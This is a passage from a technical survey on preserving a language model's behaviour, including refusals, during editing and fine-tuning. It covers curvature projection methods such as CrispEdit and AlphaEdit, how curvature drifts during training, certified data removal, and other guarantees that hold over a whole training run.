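$$D = \ell(f_\theta)-\ell(f_{\theta_0})-\nabla\ell(f_{\theta_0})^\top(f_\theta-f_{\theta_0}) .$$

Its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $J^\top\big(\nabla\ell(f_\theta)-\nabla\ell(f_{\theta_0})\big)$, where $J$ is the matrix of the outputs' derivatives. At $\theta_0$ the two terms in the bracket are equal, so the gradient is zero however steep the loss is. Differentiating again gives $J^\top H_\ell J$, where $H_\ell$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. There are also terms with the network's own second derivatives, but each is multiplied by the same bracket and vanishes. Averaged over the reference texts, this leaves

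$$D\approx\tfrac12\Delta^\top G\,\Delta,\qquad G=\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top H_\ell J\big],$$

and $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix.

With the usual loss for language models, $D$ is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, and $G$ is the Fisher matrix. CrispEdit therefore protects what the model currently predicts, but the loss can still change to first order. For example, if the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.50 to 0.49 in a two-way choice, the divergence is 0.0002, while the loss rises by 0.02.

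CrispEdit enforces the constraint by projecting every gradient to remove its components along the top eigenvectors of $G$. Together these eigenvectors account for a share $\gamma$ of the total curvature, typically 70% or 90% in the main batch experiments. The remaining directions are only approximately a null space, since they still account for 10% to 30% of the curvature, spread thinly over a very large number of directions. The listed optimiser is Adam, whose rescaling after the projection may add further leakage, as it may in NSPO.

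### Projecting without the full matrix

One of the matrices that CrispEdit edits in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, or about 59 million weights. Its Gauss–Newton matrix would have $3.4\times10^{15}$ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces it with two much smaller matrices,

$$G\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top],$$

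where $a$ is the layer's input and $g$ the gradient at its output. Together they have about 222 million entries.

K-FAC treats inputs and output gradients as independent and ignores curvature between different layers. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that this cross-layer curvature was not zero in a real network. CrispEdit edits five neighbouring layers at once, so the approximation could miss some interference between them.

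Even with K-FAC, writing out the projector would take too much memory. But each eigenvector of $A\otimes S$ combines one eigenvector of $A$ with one of $S$, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. The projection therefore takes three steps:

1. Rotate the gradient matrix $Q$ into the two sets of eigenvectors, giving $U_S^\top Q\,U_A$.
2. Set to zero every entry whose eigenvalue product is above the cut-off.
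3. Rotate the result back.

Suppose $A$ has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and $S$ has eigenvalues 5 and 0.01. The four products are 50, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. With a cut-off of 1, CrispEdit freezes only the first. A method that uses only the inputs and protects the direction with eigenvalue 10 would freeze two entries, with curvatures of 50 and 0.1.

### A larger set of allowed directions

Ikram and colleagues prove that this extra freedom is general. For a single layer, every update in the null space of the recorded inputs is also in the null space of $G$. Such an update leaves the model's predictions on those inputs unchanged, so its curvature under $G$ is zero. The converse is false, because a change in this layer's output may not carry through the later layers to the predictions. AlphaEdit's allowed directions are therefore a subset of CrispEdit's, and Ikram and colleagues expect the larger set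 to make edits more successful with less damage.

However, the additional directions in the null space of $G$ are safe only near the starting point, whereas an update that satisfies AlphaEdit's condition exactly is safe at any size. Suppose a layer's output is a single weight $w$, now at zero, and the rest of the network squares it. The square has zero slope at zero, so $G$ is zero and CrispEdit would allow any change to $w$. But moving $w$ to 1 changes the final output from 0 to 1.

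The proof also concerns exact null spaces, and both methods use approximate ones. With different cut-offs, neither set need contain the other.

### Tests on images and language models

Ikram and colleagues first compared several kinds of curvature on LeNet-5, an image network small enough that they could compute its exact Hessian. They trained it to 99% accuracy on MNIST digits, then fine-tuned it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, while projecting every gradient. They varied $\gamma$ to measure how much MNIST accuracy each method lost as it gained accuracy on Fashion-MNIST.

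The exact Hessian gave the best trade-off. The Gauss–Newton matrix came close, and K-FAC followed it reasonably well, but projecting using layer inputs alone did clearly worse. In this test, the projector was recomputed whenever the parameters had changed by more than 25%, to correct for drift. No run without this step was reported.

For language models, CrispEdit computed the curvature from Wikipedia text and wrote 3,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct as one batch, while its sequential version, CrispEdit-Seq, wrote them in groups of 100. The edited model answered questions in its own words, and another language model graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions asked with and without a short instruction. Before editing, the model scored 69.5% on MMLU and 73.5% on GSM8K.

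| Dataset | Method | With instruction | Question alone | MMLU | GSM8K | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | Fine-tuning, no projection | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 439 |
| | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 4 |
| | CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 | 44 |
| CounterFact | Fine-tuning, no projection | 12.3 | 1.6 | 67.4 | 18.0 | 4 |
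| | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 | 356 |
| | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 3 |
| | CrispEdit-Seq | 66.5 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 73.0 | 35 |
| WikiBigEdit | Fine-tuning, no projection | 23.3 | 4.2 | 69.5 | 59.0 | 5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 457 |
| | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 6 |
| | CrispEdit-Seq | 66.7 | 40.8 | 69.2 | 73.0 | 39 |

CrispEdit preserved general abilities far better than AlphaEdit. The GSM8K scores come from only 200 problems, so a difference of two or three points could be chance, but AlphaEdit's losses are much larger. Fine-tuning without the projection also seriously damaged general abilities, which shows that the projection protected them. The times for CrispEdit appear to leave out the initial curvature calculation, which a developer can do once and reuse.

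Edit success was more mixed. AlphaEdit writes facts in sequence, so CrispEdit-Seq is the fairer comparison. CrispEdit-Seq had higher edit success than AlphaEdit on ZsRE but lower on CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, with or without the instruction. The larger set of allowed directions seems mainly to have reduced the damage, without reliably making edits more successful.

CrispEdit also failed to protect neighbouring facts. Specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.4% before editing to 55.2% with CrispEdit and 52.3% with CrispEdit-Seq, both close to chance, compared with 69.1% for AlphaEdit. Average performance on Wikipedia text is evidently a poor indicator of whether an edit preserves the facts closest to it.

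After 10,000 ZsRE edits, CrispEdit had 77.4% success and an MMLU score of 68.5%, while AlphaEdit had fallen to 0.3% and 22.8%. But CrispEdit made these edits as a single batch, so this does not test a long sequence of separate updates. On a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 3,000 ZsRE edits lowered the instruction-following score from 48.3% to 32.8%.

On ZsRE, raising the threshold $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.99 reduced edit success from 80.5% to 37.8%, with little change in general abilities. On CounterFact, lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5 reduced the GSM8K score to 43.5%.

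### Which text stands for the model's abilities

Any curvature matrix depends on the texts used to compute it. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, show how much this matters for editors such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which calculate each update from a formula. They consider the update that satisfies $\Delta W K=R$, where $K$ holds the new keys and $R$ the required changes in output, while minimising the curvature $A\otimes S$. The solution is

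$$\Delta W = R\,(K^\top A^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top A^{-1} .$$

The output factor $S$ drops out because the constraint already fixes what the update does to the new keys. The only remaining choice is how the update affects other inputs, and that choice depends only on $A$. MEMIT and AlphaEdit likewise use only the inputs, so these editors' only information about the abilities they should protect comes from the sample of inputs.

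The standard sample comes from Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code. Kwon and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to an OLMo-2 model, whose training data are public. With the Wikipedia sample, the edited model scored 35.2% on GSM8K and 14.0% on HumanEval, a programming test. With a sample from the model's pretraining mixture, it scored 48.5% and 23.8%, although the edits generalised slightly less well.

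Their method has the model write the sample by continuing from one random token, and records the layer inputs along the way. This needs no outside data and takes about two hours per model. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in a batch, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K with this sample and 10.9% with a Wikipedia sample. After 5,000 edits in sequence, the scores were 56.6% and 0.2%. Neither the editor nor its projection formula changed, so much of what looks like accumulated damage can come from the projector never having covered some abilities.

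CrispEdit also uses Wikipedia, yet it kept its GSM8K score with as few as 50 texts. It does not prescribe a layer's output, so the output factor does affect its updates, which may make it less dependent on the sample. The comparison is loose, though, because the models and the number of edits differ. Kwon and colleagues did not test refusals either. A model that continues from random tokens probably writes few refusals of dangerous requests, so a developer who wants to protect refusals would have to add examples of them.

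### Refreshing the projection

A curvature matrix describes the loss only around the weights where it was computed. CrispEdit computes the curvature for general abilities once, on the unedited model. CrispEdit-Seq adds curvature from each new group of edits but never recomputes the original curvature.

In the earlier example, where the sensitive direction turns, the protected loss was $\tfrac12\lambda(y-kx^2)^2$ with $k=0.05$ and $\lambda=100$, which is minimized along the curve $y=kx^2$. A projector fixed at the origin let this loss rise from 0 to 2.0 by $x=2$.

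Now recompute the projector each time $x$ has advanced by $\delta=0.1$. Between refreshes, the path follows the tangent to the parabola, and by the end of each interval it has fallen behind the valley floor by

$$k(x+\delta)^2-kx^2-2kx\,\delta = k\delta^2 = 0.0005 .$$

Over 20 intervals the lag adds up to 0.01, so the damage is $\tfrac12\times100\times0.01^2=0.005$, which is 400 times less than with the fixed projector. In this example the damage is proportional to $\delta^2$, so refreshing the projector twice as often cuts the damage to a quarter.

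Refreshing the projector does not repair earlier damage, because each new projector preserves the model as it is at that moment, including any errors it has already picked up. The errors from each lag therefore add up, and removing them would require pulling the model back towards its original behaviour.

The 25% rule from the image test is too loose to protect refusals in a language model. If the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model have a typical size of 0.02, the weight vector has a length of about 1,700. The fine-tuned models that Kim and colleagues studied lost refusals after their weights moved a distance of at most about 6, which is less than half a per cent of that length, so the 25% rule would never have triggered a refresh.

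### How fast curvature moves

How often to refresh depends on how quickly curvature changes during training. Most measurements concern sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness tends to rise while training is stable, which they call progressive sharpening. In one image network trained with very small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. If a protected loss sharpened by the same factor, a direction the projector had left free because it was nearly flat could become about 350 times as sensitive. Sharpness rose less in wider networks.

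With an ordinary step size $\eta$, the sharpness stops rising near $2/\eta$. On a quadratic with curvature $a$, gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta a$ at each step. When $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so the parameters oscillate with growing amplitude. Real networks also start to oscillate, but then the sharpness falls back and hovers around $2/\eta$, a regime known as the edge of stability.

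A second-order expansion can't explain why training survives there. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, use the third-order term. If the parameters are displaced by $x$ along the top eigenvector $u$, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla L + x\,s\,u + \tfrac12x^2\,\nabla s ,$$

where $s$ is the sharpness. As $x$ swings between positive and negative values, the middle term averages to zero. The last term does not, because $x^2$ is never negative, so the oscillation steadily pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness.

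When one eigenvalue is at the edge, the averaged path follows the loss gradient with its component along $\nabla s$ removed. Training thus behaves like a projection method that can hold the sharpness constant for a long time, because the projection changes along with the parameters. In a small image transformer trained with $\eta=0.01$, the sharpness reached $2/\eta=200$ at about step 2,900. After that, the real path stayed close to this central flow and moved steadily away from ordinary gradient flow. *Edge Flow* (2026) refines the model to reproduce how sharpness first overshoots $2/\eta$ and then settles. Predictions based on gradient flow, including the quartic law, should therefore become less reliable once training reaches the edge.

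Sharpening also occurs in large language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that curvature along the update direction in OLMo-2 7B fell early, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the shorter training stage that followed. The learning rate fell over most of this period, which raised the stability limit and left room for sharpening.

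#### Directions as well as sizes

A projector depends mainly on the directions of high curvature, and researchers have measured these less often. The usual test compares the sensitive subspaces at consecutive checkpoints, where an overlap of 1 means that they are identical. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, point out that a small enough step makes any two subspaces look alike. They measure instability instead,

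$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\text{overlap}}}{\|\theta-\theta'\|} ,$$

which is the rotation per unit of distance.

In two small image classifiers with ten classes, only the subspace of the top nine directions was stable by this measure. Smaller and larger subspaces rotated more, even though most of them had nearly perfect overlap. In a third network, with three convolutional layers and batch normalisation, no subspace became stable, and this was again not visible in the overlap. CrispEdit chooses the size of its subspace by the share of the curvature it captures, which does not guarantee that the subspace is stable.

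The stability of high-curvature directions also depends on the optimiser. Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, tracked the top Hessian eigenvector of a small digit classifier for 100,000 steps. The eigenvector partly stabilised with plain stochastic gradient descent, but with Adam it ended up almost unrelated to its earlier direction. Some of this movement may be harmless, because eigenvectors can swap places within a subspace that stays fixed.

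All these measurements concern the training loss of a network that started from random weights. The curvature of a protected behaviour could change more slowly during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights much less. But Guo and colleagues saw the curvature for refusals rise 11-fold in one matrix after only 100 examples.

### What a refresh costs

Refreshing the curvature estimates seems to take little compute when only a few layers are edited. CrispEdit-Seq already computes new K-FAC factors and a new projector for each group of 100 edits. On ZsRE, it processed 30 groups in 44 minutes, or about 90 seconds each, including the editing. That run used only 30 Wikipedia texts to represent general abilities, so recomputing their curvature each time should add little time. Kwon and colleagues' method can also reuse its model-generated text and recompute only the layer inputs.

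Tracking the exact Hessian of a whole model is much harder. Finding its top eigenvectors requires repeated Hessian-vector products, sometimes hundreds, which the fast attention software used for large models often cannot compute. According to Kalra and colleagues, most studies have therefore stopped at models with around ten million parameters.

*Taming Curvature* (2026) reports that five such products are enough to track the top curvature of a transformer if each search starts from the previous answer. In a four-layer model, successive top eigenvectors differed by less than 0.1 radians, apart from a few spikes. This drift is slow enough to track, but it does not justify a fixed projector, because 16 turns of 0.1 radians in the same direction add up to about a right angle.

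A developer could also refresh only when a quick test shows it is needed. Kalra and colleagues measure how large a step on one loss can be before another loss starts to rise. This takes five or six forward passes. They used the measure to choose how much pretraining data to mix into mathematics training for OLMo-2 7B. It suggested a share of about 70%, but in actual training runs, about 60% gave the best balance.

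The test would need a small change to work with projected updates. If an update has exactly no first-order effect on the protected loss, any positive curvature makes that loss rise immediately, so the measured step size is zero even when the damage is slight. The test could instead measure how far the model can move before the protected loss rises by a set amount, which would avoid this problem and take a similar amount of computation.

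## Guarantees that hold for a whole training run

To guarantee that a protected behaviour survives a whole training run, a developer needs four things that a first-order argument leaves out:

- a named quantity to protect, such as the average refusal loss on a fixed set of prompts;
- a bound on that quantity's curvature at every point the parameters may reach;
- a running total of the error;
- a rule for stopping training or repairing the model when the total reaches a limit.

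### The smoothness bound

Suppose training starts at a stationary point of the protected loss $U$, where its gradient is zero. Let $\beta$ be the largest curvature, positive or negative, that $U$ has in any direction at any point within a distance $R$ of the start. The gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, so at a distance $s$ its length is at most $\beta s$. Adding up the slope along a straight line from start to finish gives

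$$|U(\theta)-U(\theta_0)| \le \int_0^R \beta s\,ds = \tfrac12\beta R^2 .$$

With $\beta = 100$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the parameters may move a distance of $R = \sqrt{0.2/100} = 0.0447$. Suppose each step has length 0.0001. Training can take 447 steps if they all point the same way, or about 200,000 on average if their directions are independent and random, though they rarely are in training.

The same bound holds away from a stationary point if the total movement is orthogonal to the starting gradient, which is the condition a first-order guarantee provides. Without that orthogonality, a starting gradient of length 10 would cut the worst case from 447 steps to 95. Curvature projection can let the parameters move ten times as far if the curvature in the remaining directions is at most 1 throughout the region.

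Recomputing the protected gradient at every step helps even more. If a step of length $s$ is orthogonal to the current gradient, it raises the loss by at most $\tfrac12\beta s^2$, here 0.0000005. Even in the worst case, training can then take 200,000 such steps, whatever their directions, as long as $\beta$ holds along the whole path. Halving the step length also halves the total error for a path of the same length. However, this method requires computing a gradient over the entire protected dataset at every step.

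A-GEM, a continual-learning method that recomputes gradients on stored examples, comes close to giving a guarantee for a whole training run. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) uses it to protect refusals during fine-tuning and states that its projection formally ensures that the loss on the stored examples does not increase. That is true only to first order, because each finite step can still raise the loss by up to $\tfrac12\beta s^2$, where $s$ is the length of the step and $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the loss. A guarantee for the whole run therefore needs a value for $\beta$ and the sum of these bounds over all steps.

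### Why the curvature is hard to bound

Measuring curvature at some points gives only a lower bound on $\beta$, because curvature may be higher between them or further along the path. In the image network where Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness rise about 350-fold, a distance limit based on the initial sharpness would have been about 19 times too long by the end.

Depth makes the problem worse because a network multiplies its layers together. For a chain of 24 weights, all equal to $w$, with the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2\cdots w_{24}-1)^2$, the curvature along the first weight is $w^{46}$. It is 1 when $w=1$ and about 80 when $w=1.1$, and no finite bound covers all weights. In networks that use ReLU, gradients can also jump, so $\beta$ may not exist.

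*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) concludes that methods that require this constant effectively cannot be used on modern networks. One such method adds noise that grows exponentially with the constant. Schioppa and colleagues' bound on the gap between two training runs also grows exponentially with a similar constant.

Ordinary fine-tuning also moves much further than 0.0447. The chat models that Kim and colleagues studied moved up to about 6. Certifying that distance with the same tolerance would require $\beta$ to be at most 0.0056.

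### Certifying a region of weights

A developer can skip $\beta$ and bound the behaviour itself over a region. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give each weight an interval, and the intervals together form a box around the current model. They then pass the intervals through the network layer by layer to find the lowest accuracy that any model in the box could have on a set of examples. An optimiser enlarges the box while keeping this worst case above a chosen threshold. After any later training, the developer moves each weight that has left its interval back to the interval's nearest end.

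The guarantee holds for any new data, optimiser and number of steps, because it depends only on the final weights. To extend it from the tested examples to others from the same source, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points of accuracy. This calculation assumes that the examples were not used to choose the box.

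The main weakness is that interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider. In a deep network, the weights in the early layers may barely be able to change. One test trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits, and the others trained only a final linear layer on frozen features, including features from language models.

Even in the small network, the box could prevent most new learning. In one MNIST experiment, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary box and 73% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a sample of the second task's data to decide which weights to leave free. A developer who doesn't know the next task cannot do this.

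### Certified data removal

Certified data removal has all four parts of a long-run guarantee, although it protects something different. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) sought to delete the influence of a training example without retraining. They control how easily someone could tell the altered model from one trained without the example. Removing the example and retraining without it both involve randomness, so each gives a probability distribution over models. Removal is $\epsilon$-certified if the two probabilities of any set of models differ by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. A weaker version also allows a small probability $\delta$ of failure.

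Weights close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a removed example was in the training data. Suppose a feature occurs in only one training example. A linear model trained with weight decay but without that example gives the feature a weight of exactly zero, so even a tiny leftover weight shows that the example was used.

The method works as follows.

1. Before training, draw a random vector $b$ whose entries have standard deviation $\sigma$. Add $b^\top w$ to the loss, where $w$ is the weight vector, and train to the minimum.
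2. To remove an example, compute the gradient $\Delta$ of its part of the loss and the Hessian $H$ of the loss on the remaining data. Move the weights by $H^{-1}\Delta$. This is one Newton step, and it is also the influence-function estimate of the effect of removal.
3. Bound the length of the gradient that remains. At the exact new minimum it would be zero.
4. Add this bound to a running total over all removals.
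5. If the total exceeds $\sigma\epsilon/c$, with $c=\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$, retrain from scratch on the remaining data with a new random vector.

The random vector $b$ masks the error left by the Newton step. If a gradient $u$ remains after the step, the weights are the exact minimum for a slightly different random vector, $b-u$. When $u$ is small compared with $\sigma$, $b$ and $b-u$ are almost equally likely, so it is hard to tell from the weights which procedure produced them.

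For logistic regression with $n$ examples of length at most 1 and regularisation strength $\lambda$, the leftover gradient is at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$. With a million examples and $\lambda=0.01$, this bound is about 0.01 per removal. If $\sigma=10$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the budget is about 2.28, which allows 228 removals before retraining. For least-squares regression, the leftover gradient is zero because one Newton step reaches the minimum of a quadratic loss.

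In practice, Guo and colleagues compute a bound from the actual data. In their MNIST test, this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound. The total error bound grows linearly with the number of examples when they are removed one at a time. When $m$ examples are removed together, the worst-case error grows with $m^2$, because a single Hessian is used to approximate a larger change in the parameters. Removing ten examples at once can therefore use ten times as much of the error budget as removing them separately.

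They also tested the method on LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs, using linear classifiers on features from a network trained on public images. Supporting more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

The proof covers linear models with a convex, sufficiently smooth loss and L2 regularisation, which penalises squared weights. The inputs may be features from a deep network if that network was trained on public data or with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. The proof does not cover removing data from the deep network itself. It also does not guarantee that accuracy or refusals will stay the same, because retraining without the data could change those too.

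#### Extensions to neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues extend certified removal to networks without assuming that the loss is convex or smooth. They first shrink the weight vector to a fixed maximum length, then fine-tune on the remaining data. At each step, they shorten the gradient to length $C_1$ if it is longer and add random noise to the weights. With a learning rate of $\gamma$, two runs can drift apart by at most $2\gamma C_1$ per step, however sharply the loss curves. The gap between them therefore grows at most linearly, whereas without the limit on the gradient it could grow exponentially. The noise hides this gap.

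The noise does serious damage. In one run on CIFAR-10 photographs, the network had about 20,000 parameters and noise of 0.25 per parameter. Each step's noise therefore had a length of about 35, while the length of the whole weight vector was capped at 20. Accuracy fell almost to zero during the 30 noisy steps, then recovered with ordinary fine-tuning. Reaching 50% accuracy took 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. This may be acceptable for deleting data, but the method would be a poor way to preserve refusals. It also becomes harder to use as the number of parameters grows.

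Most other recent extensions still depend on convexity. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves convergence for Newton-type methods even when the models with and without the data are far apart, and matches the shape of the noise to the Hessian. Its working example is a regularised linear model. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) covers training by several parties without a central server, but only for convex losses. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) relaxes the definition to allow the guarantee to fail for a small share of possible datasets.

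*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common approach for networks, which is to add a constant to the Hessian's eigenvalues so that a Newton step makes sense. According to Koloskova and colleagues, the guarantee for this approach still requires a smooth loss and knowledge of the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) suggests that its proof should extend to some non-convex losses if the minimum stays in the same basin after removal and the loss is strongly convex throughout that basin, which is again a bound on curvature over a region.

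### Alternatives without a curvature bound

Four other approaches avoid Taylor expansions. Only the first can give an exact guarantee before training begins.

| Approach | Guarantee | Inputs covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen parameters or separate modules | identical outputs | every input that takes the old path unchanged | extra or reserved parameters, and a way to choose the path |
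| Replay of old data | none in advance | stored examples influence training | storage and extra computation at each step |
| Enforced KL limit | bounded change in the probability of any answer | the prompts measured | running those prompts after each update |
| Repeated behavioural testing | a failure rate below some limit, with chosen confidence | prompts from the same source as the test | new prompts and graded answers |

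#### Frozen parameters and separate modules

Lanzillotta and colleagues describe two well-known designs that freeze old parameters. PackNet prunes the network after each task, freezes the weights that the task still needs, and trains later tasks with the rest. Progressive Networks freeze the existing parameters and add new ones for every task. In both designs, the model's output for an old input cannot change if the model computes it using only the same frozen parameters, in the same way as before. Unlike GPM's exact layer constraint, this guarantee covers inputs that nobody recorded.

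Freezing a model's parameters does not guarantee that its behaviour is preserved if new parameters are added to the same computation. If an old layer computes $ax$ and a new module adds $bx$, the output changes from $ax$ to $(a+b)x$ even though $a$ is frozen. LoRA works this way, so a LoRA adapter can weaken refusals while the original weights stay frozen. Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly but also removes the new skill. A router that chooses between the two must therefore send every dangerous request to the original model, and this routing also has to be verified.

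Freezing only the weights that matter for safety would take less memory, but researchers disagree about which weights those are. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied published methods for finding such "safety regions" to ten datasets. For most methods and models, between 28% and 72% of the components found with at least one dataset were found with all ten. This share fell considerably after they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary requests.

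This is a strict test, because even if each dataset independently identified 95% of the same true region and nothing else, only about 60% of that region would appear in all ten results. The overlap is far above chance, so the methods find something in common. But Li and colleagues give good reason to doubt that any one dataset identifies the whole region. Even freezing the right weights would not keep the outputs constant if other weights on the same path could change.

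#### Replay

Alssum and colleagues compared replay with other continual-learning methods for preserving refusals while fine-tuning three language models. Dark Experience Replay (DER) worked best. It stores unsafe prompts with their refusals and the aligned model's logits, which are the scores the model turns into word probabilities. During fine-tuning, DER penalises the squared difference between the stored and current logits.

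DER gave lower attack success rates than the other methods, with both harmless and partly harmful data. However, training can still increase DER's penalty if that improves performance on the user's task enough, so the penalty does not limit the final change. Learning without Forgetting, another method compared, needs no stored prompts because it matches the old and new models' internal states on the user's own data. If those data contain no dangerous requests, its penalty does not measure refusals.

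#### Limits on output changes

A limit on KL divergence restricts how much the model's behavior can change, however far its weights have moved, and needs no assumption about curvature. If the divergence between the original and new distributions over complete answers to a prompt is $D$, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any set of answers changes by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. With $D=0.02$, a model that refused a request 99% of the time still refuses it at least 89% of the time.

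The limit has to apply to each prompt, not just to the average. An average divergence of 0.02 over 1,000 prompts adds up to 20, and changing one prompt from 99% refusal to 1% can add as little as 4.5 to that total. Four prompts could therefore change this much while the average stayed within the limit. Divergence also accumulates over the length of an answer. An average of 0.001 per token becomes 0.2 over 200 tokens, which allows a change of up to 32 percentage points.

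To enforce a limit instead of just penalising change, a developer must measure the divergence after each update and undo any update that exceeds the limit. Even then, the guarantee covers only the prompts on which divergence was measured.

#### Repeated testing

Behavioural testing can statistically limit how often a model fails on new prompts. If a model passes all of 1,000 randomly drawn tests, its failure rate on prompts from the same source is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If 100 checkpoints are tested this way, the limit rises only to about 0.76% to keep 95% confidence that it holds for all of them. Whenever a checkpoint fails a test, the developer can return to the last one that passed.

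If test results influence later training, however, the next test needs new prompts, because training may have adapted to the old ones. The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Even if the measured failure rate is 0.3%, an attacker who can search for prompts that fail could cause failures more often than that.

### Perfect memory and NP-hardness

A guarantee that covers all possible tasks is fundamentally harder to obtain. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) defines a continual learner as optimal if, after each task, it finds parameters that meet a chosen standard on that task and every earlier one. Each task has a set of acceptable parameters, and the learner must stay in the intersection of all the sets so far.

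The memory result holds because a later task may rule out the learner's current solution. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the first task accepts any value from 0 to 1. The learner stores only its current value, 0.5. If the second task accepts only values from 0.9 to 1.2, then values from 0.9 to 1 satisfy both tasks, but the learner has no stored information that identifies them. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal learner needs what they call perfect memory if later tasks can single out any remaining solution. This means it must be able to reconstruct at least one representative of every distinguishable kind of solution that is still acceptable.

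A guarantee for a whole training run does not always require keeping all the old data. In the example, the two endpoints are enough. For linear regression, Peng and colleagues store one solution and a basis for the directions that leave all earlier tasks' predictions unchanged. This storage never grows, because each new task can only reduce the set of solutions.

Knoblauch and colleagues show that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets of acceptable parameters are sufficiently varied. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof reduces continual learning to deciding whether two sets intersect. The result applies to families of sets that include all polytopes (shapes with flat sides), and the example they give is linear models with a limit on prediction error.

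That case seems too strong. Each training example contributes linear inequalities, and a learner that stores them can find a common solution in polynomial time by linear programming. This objection does not apply to the theorem's other case, a more complicated family of shapes called tropical hypersurfaces. Worst-case hardness is still plausible for neural networks, since fitting even a three-neuron network to a dataset can be NP-hard.

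Neither result rules out useful guarantees in narrower settings. Peng and colleagues avoid the hardness result by assuming that one solution is best for every task. Knoblauch and colleagues leave open whether efficient approximations with guarantees exist. The theorems require the learner to succeed at every new task. A developer who wants to preserve refusals can instead reject an update that would damage them and accept that the model learns less.
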